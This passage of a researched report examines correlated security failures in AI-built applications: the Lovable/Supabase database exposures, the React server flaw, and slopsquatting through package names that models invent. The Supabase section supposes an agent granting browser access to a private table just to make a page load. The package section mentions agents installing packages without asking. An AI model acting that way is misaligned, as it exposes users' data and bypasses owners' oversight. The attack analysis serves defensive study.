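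The average yearly loss is the same in both cases, but the losses are spread differently over time. With one framework, all 1,000 applications fail in one year out of 100, and none fail in the other 99. With ten frameworks, applications fail in about one year out of ten, and the loss is nearly always 100 applications. Two frameworks have flaws in the same year about once in 230 years, and the chance that all ten fail in one year is negligible.

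The owner of one application faces a 1% risk in both cases and has no reason to pay for variety, but the difference matters to everyone else. If 100 booking pages fail, their owners can hire someone to repair them and customers can use other businesses. If 1,000 fail in the same week, there may not be enough people to do the repairs. This harm is collective, like the switching costs that Farrell and Klemperer describe, and nobody who picks a framework has to bear it.

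A framework's popularity probably affects its risk, which the example leaves out. Suppose an attack costs $50,000 to develop and earns $100 from each application. It would be profitable against 1,000 applications, but not against 100. Popularity can therefore attract attackers, but it can also attract people who find and fix flaws first. If they halve the yearly chance to 0.5%, the average loss falls to five applications a year, although all 1,000 can still fail together.

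The example also assumes that the ten frameworks are independent. If they all contain the same smaller library, a flaw in that library affects all 1,000 applications. Finally, the example assumes that attackers reach every application before anyone can act, but a large hosting company can sometimes block an attack for all its customers at once.

### Missing access rules in Lovable applications

The application builder Lovable uses React, Tailwind and Supabase, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases along with logins, file storage and other services. A visitor's browser can send requests directly to a Supabase database, using a key in the web page that Supabase intends to be public. Because this key is public, the database relies on row-level security, a set of rules that determine which rows each visitor may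 read or change. If the gym owner's page ran on Supabase, one rule might let members see only their own bookings. Without any such rule, a stranger could read everyone's bookings.

On 20 March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked at Lovable's competitor Replit, found that one Lovable site exposed the e-mail addresses of about 500 users. Palmer and a colleague then checked 1,645 projects from a showcase on Lovable's website. Palmer (2025) reports in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that 170 of them (10.3%) had inadequate rules, and that the exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for other services. The scan covered only home pages, so it probably missed some exposed data. It also covered only featured projects, which may be more or less secure than the rest.

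Lovable added a security scan in April 2025, but Palmer found that it checked only whether a rule existed, not whether the rule was correct. A site that Palmer retested in May still let outsiders change its data. The public catalogue of software flaws lists the problem as CVE-2025-48757, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. But Albergotti (2025) reported in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* that Lovable had told users in April that a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure".

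The security executive Alex Stamos told Albergotti that applications should fetch data on a user's behalf instead of letting users query the database directly. He said of the direct approach, "The odds of doing it correctly are extremely low."

Later scans covered far more sites.

| Scan | What the firm checked | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Palmer, March 2025 | 1,645 featured Lovable projects | 170 with inadequate rules (10%) |
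| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 websites that use Supabase | 16,326 databases readable without a login (5%), 9,104 of them with personal data |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects that use Supabase | 24,664 that send database records without a login (71%), 7,403 of them with e-mail addresses (21% of projects) |

The percentages are not comparable. UpGuard asked each site for one table with a common name, according to *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page from Abbi Labs, which sells such checks. UpGuard would therefore have missed exposed data in other tables. Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg, counted any records that a page sent to a visitor who had not logged in. Many of those may be public on purpose, such as a shop's list of products, but others clearly are not, such as the more than 200,000 chat messages and over 80,000 profiles from a forum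 that KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) mentions.

### What assistants added to the exposure

There is direct evidence that Lovable made the important choices in the applications built with it. Supabase says on a customer page that people who use Lovable never ask for a database. Lovable decides what the application needs, creates the tables and writes the security rules for many of the million projects that people start on it each week. This was less automatic in early 2025, when users connected their own Supabase accounts. Palmer guessed at the time that many of them didn't understand row-level security.

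It is less clear that assistants make this mistake more often than people do. Google's Firebase has a similar design, and in March 2024 researchers found about 124 million unprotected records in 900 applications that used it, according to Willison (2024). Only 24% of the owners they contacted fixed the problem. In 2021, well before agents could build an application, Check Point Research's *Mobile app developers' misconfiguration of third party services* described open databases behind mobile apps, including one that revealed private chats between taxi drivers and passengers.

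UpGuard found more than 16,000 Supabase databases exposing personal data and blames applications built by coding agents, Loupia (2026) reports in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*. Testing that explanation would require comparing applications built by agents with applications built by people, on the same platform, at the same age and with the same scan. Nobody has published such a comparison.

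Assistants could widen the exposure simply by building more applications. Agents now create 60% of Supabase's new databases, according to *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026). If agents and people left out the rules equally often, agents would still create most of the new databases without them. Many of these applications belong to people who can't program and would otherwise have built nothing.

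The problem extends beyond Lovable and Supabase. The security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other files made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit (Palmer's own employer) and Netlify. About 5,000 contained sensitive company data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). Some of the tools made everything public unless the user changed a setting. In those cases, the service's default caused the exposure, and a better coding model would not have changed that default.

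### What Supabase could change for everyone

Supabase's software worked as documented in these cases, but the exposed projects shared an unsafe default. Every new table in the standard part of the database was open to requests from browsers until someone added rules. A shared default can make many projects fail at once, much as a shared bug can, but the company that sets the default can change it for all future projects.

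During 2025, Supabase began automatically enabling row-level security for tables created in its dashboard and e-mailing owners whose tables lacked it, according to Supabase (2026). Tables that agents created by other routes got this protection only if the owner had set it up. On 30 May 2026, Supabase began keeping new tables in new projects closed to browser requests until someone explicitly grants access, and on 30 October it applied the same rule to existing projects. Supabase's *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026) attributes the rule to agents creating tables that nobody checks, whereas a person used to review each database change.

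The change came 19 months after Palmer first wrote to Lovable. It left existing tables unchanged, because closing them would have broken applications that relied on open access. If the gym owner's table was open in September, it stayed open in November. The UpGuard and Crissy Field scans used data from before the final step, so they can't show whether the new default works.

Agents may also undo this protection. When the database denies a request, it returns an error that includes the command for granting access, which Supabase presents as a way for agents to correct themselves. An agent trying only to get a page to load could run that command on a table that should have stayed private, leaving the row-level rules as the only protection.

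### The React flaw of December 2025

In the React case, the fault was in the shared code itself. React Server Components let a website prepare parts of a page on the server before sending them to the browser. On 3 December 2025, React's maintainers disclosed that a flaw in the code that reads visitors' requests for this feature let attackers run commands on the server without logging in. The flaw, CVE-2025-55182, has the maximum severity score of 10. It affected the server packages of React 19 and, through them, Next.js 15 and 16 and several smaller frameworks. A new Next.js site was vulnerable even if its standard code was unchanged, but sites that used React only in the browser were unaffected.

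The cloud security firm Wiz found vulnerable versions of React or Next.js in 39% of the cloud environments it monitored. By 8 December the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems, had found vulnerable code at more than 165,000 internet addresses and 644,000 domain names. Amazon's security staff saw groups linked to the Chinese state trying to use the flaw within hours of its announcement. Other attackers followed, and some used the servers they broke into to mine cryptocurrency. These counts cover vulnerable systems, and the number of sites that attackers actually entered is unknown.

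React's maintainers had received the report on 29 November and used the next few days to prepare a fix with the large hosting companies. On 2 December, the day before the announcement, Cloudflare, which passes web traffic to millions of sites, switched on a filter for all its customers, including those on free plans. Vercel did the same for the sites it hosts. A gym owner whose page ran on Vercel therefore had some protection before hearing of the flaw, while the owner of a site on an ordinary rented server had to notice the news and install the update. Most sites only had to install a patched version, because the maintainers had published a fix for each affected version line.

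The filters detect known forms of an attack, and researchers soon found ways around some of the filters, so both companies also told customers to update. Cloudflare's network is also a component that many sites share, and on 5 December, while the company was adjusting its systems to catch more of these attacks, a change caused errors for roughly 25 minutes in about 28% of the web traffic it carried.

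The claim that assistants enlarged this exposure is an inference from tests in which agents favoured Next.js and Vercel, and from standing instructions that name Next.js as a default. But React and Next.js were leading tools before coding agents existed, and the scans detected software versions but did not identify who chose them. Assistants' habit of using old versions could have protected some projects, since stable releases of Next.js 13 and 14 did not have the flaw. That protection would have been luck, because old versions usually have more known flaws. A researcher could look for an effect by taking public repositories of the same age and comparing how many used a vulnerable version among those with and without an agent's configuration file.

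### Packages that do not exist

Language models sometimes tell users to install a library that nobody has published. The installation normally fails. But anyone can register an unclaimed name on npm or PyPI, so an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models invent and wait for people to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models mention packages that do not exist, using 576,000 answers from 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov (2026) repeated the test in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, using the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The table gives the results from the paper's corrected version of November 2026.

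| Model | Invented share of package mentions | In Python | In JavaScript | Share of answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

None of the five beat the best model of 2024, which had a rate of 3.59%. Open models clearly improved, since DeepSeek V3.2 did about as well as the commercial ones. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate by mentions but the lowest by answers, partly because it declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts.

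The first version of the study, from May 2026, reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. It checked names against package lists from 2025, so it counted some newer packages as invented. It also counted correct import names that differ from the installation name, such as `cv2` for `opencv-python`. Churilov later checked every name against the live registries, using two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, which lowered each model's rate by about a fifth. The study still counts some real packages as invented and misses some invented ones, because the check covers only common import names and overlooks several ways of writing an installation command.

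All five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm (the May version reported 127). By Churilov's counts, these make up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but about 42% of all mentions of invented names. If an attacker registered one of the 104, users of models from four different companies could install the same malicious package, and switching among these models would not protect a developer.

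Outsiders can't register some of the names on the list, because four of the npm names belong to a namespace reserved for one organisation and PyPI blocks some names. More than half of the 104 names differ by a single character from the name of a real package, so they resemble the misspellings that attackers were registering long before language models wrote code.

### Registered names and real harm

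Churilov published the list of shared names by mistake on 30 April 2026 and removed it on 7 November. Attackers could have used the list, so the mistake made it possible to compare published names with unpublished ones. In the main comparison, none of 87 published names had been registered, while 2 of 101 similar unpublished names had been. The groups were too small to detect an increase unless the registration rate rose to about 10%, so publication may still have had a small effect.

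Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented package names, or 1.1%. One of those packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect most of the packages. Researchers also register such names to keep attackers out. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

The models contribute directly by producing the false names, but the evidence of harm is much weaker. Churilov did not measure how many people installed a malicious package because an assistant suggested it. The tested models could not search the web or run their code, and an agent that can do both might find the right name. But if the agent installs packages without asking, the user loses a chance to notice a strange name first. Whether agents raise or lower the risk probably depends on how each one handles a failed installation,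 which this kind of test doesn't cover.

### When shared code is the safer choice

For many applications, an agent can write code for that project alone instead of using a shared component, as Claude Code often did in Amplifying's tests. Suppose each of the 1,000 applications has its own code for logins and permissions, with a 3% chance of a serious flaw each year. The average loss is then 30 applications a year instead of 10. There is almost no chance of losing more than about 50 in any year, but some will be lost almost every year, and each flaw needs its own repair.

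The 3% figure is invented, but agents clearly do leave such flaws. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) collects 1,186 flaws in applications built by describing them to an AI. The largest group, 29% of the flaws, was broken access control, which lets users see or do things they shouldn't. It affected 64% of the applications. Small applications averaged 0.85 flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.22 in the largest. These counts don't show that people would have done better, since broken access control is also very common in software that people write.

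Shared components also make flaws easier to fix. In September 2026 Supabase released an update that closed 44 known flaws in PostgreSQL, according to Firerun's *Supabase Patches 44 Postgres CVEs, Some Fixes Need Your Action* (2026). New projects received it automatically. Owners of existing projects had to start the upgrade themselves, and four of the fixes could require further work, but they didn't have to find the flaws or write the repairs. If each project had built its own database, no single update could have fixed them all. The benefit depends on someone continuing to maintain the component, and Tailwind's loss of income shows that heavy use doesn't guarantee this.

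Security measures can favour incumbents. A company worried about invented or malicious packages can restrict its agents either to those on an approved list or to those that have been public for some time. These rules are sensible, but they shut out new libraries. An approved list would probably consist mostly of popular packages, and the maker of a better package would have to persuade each company's security team before any agent there could try it.
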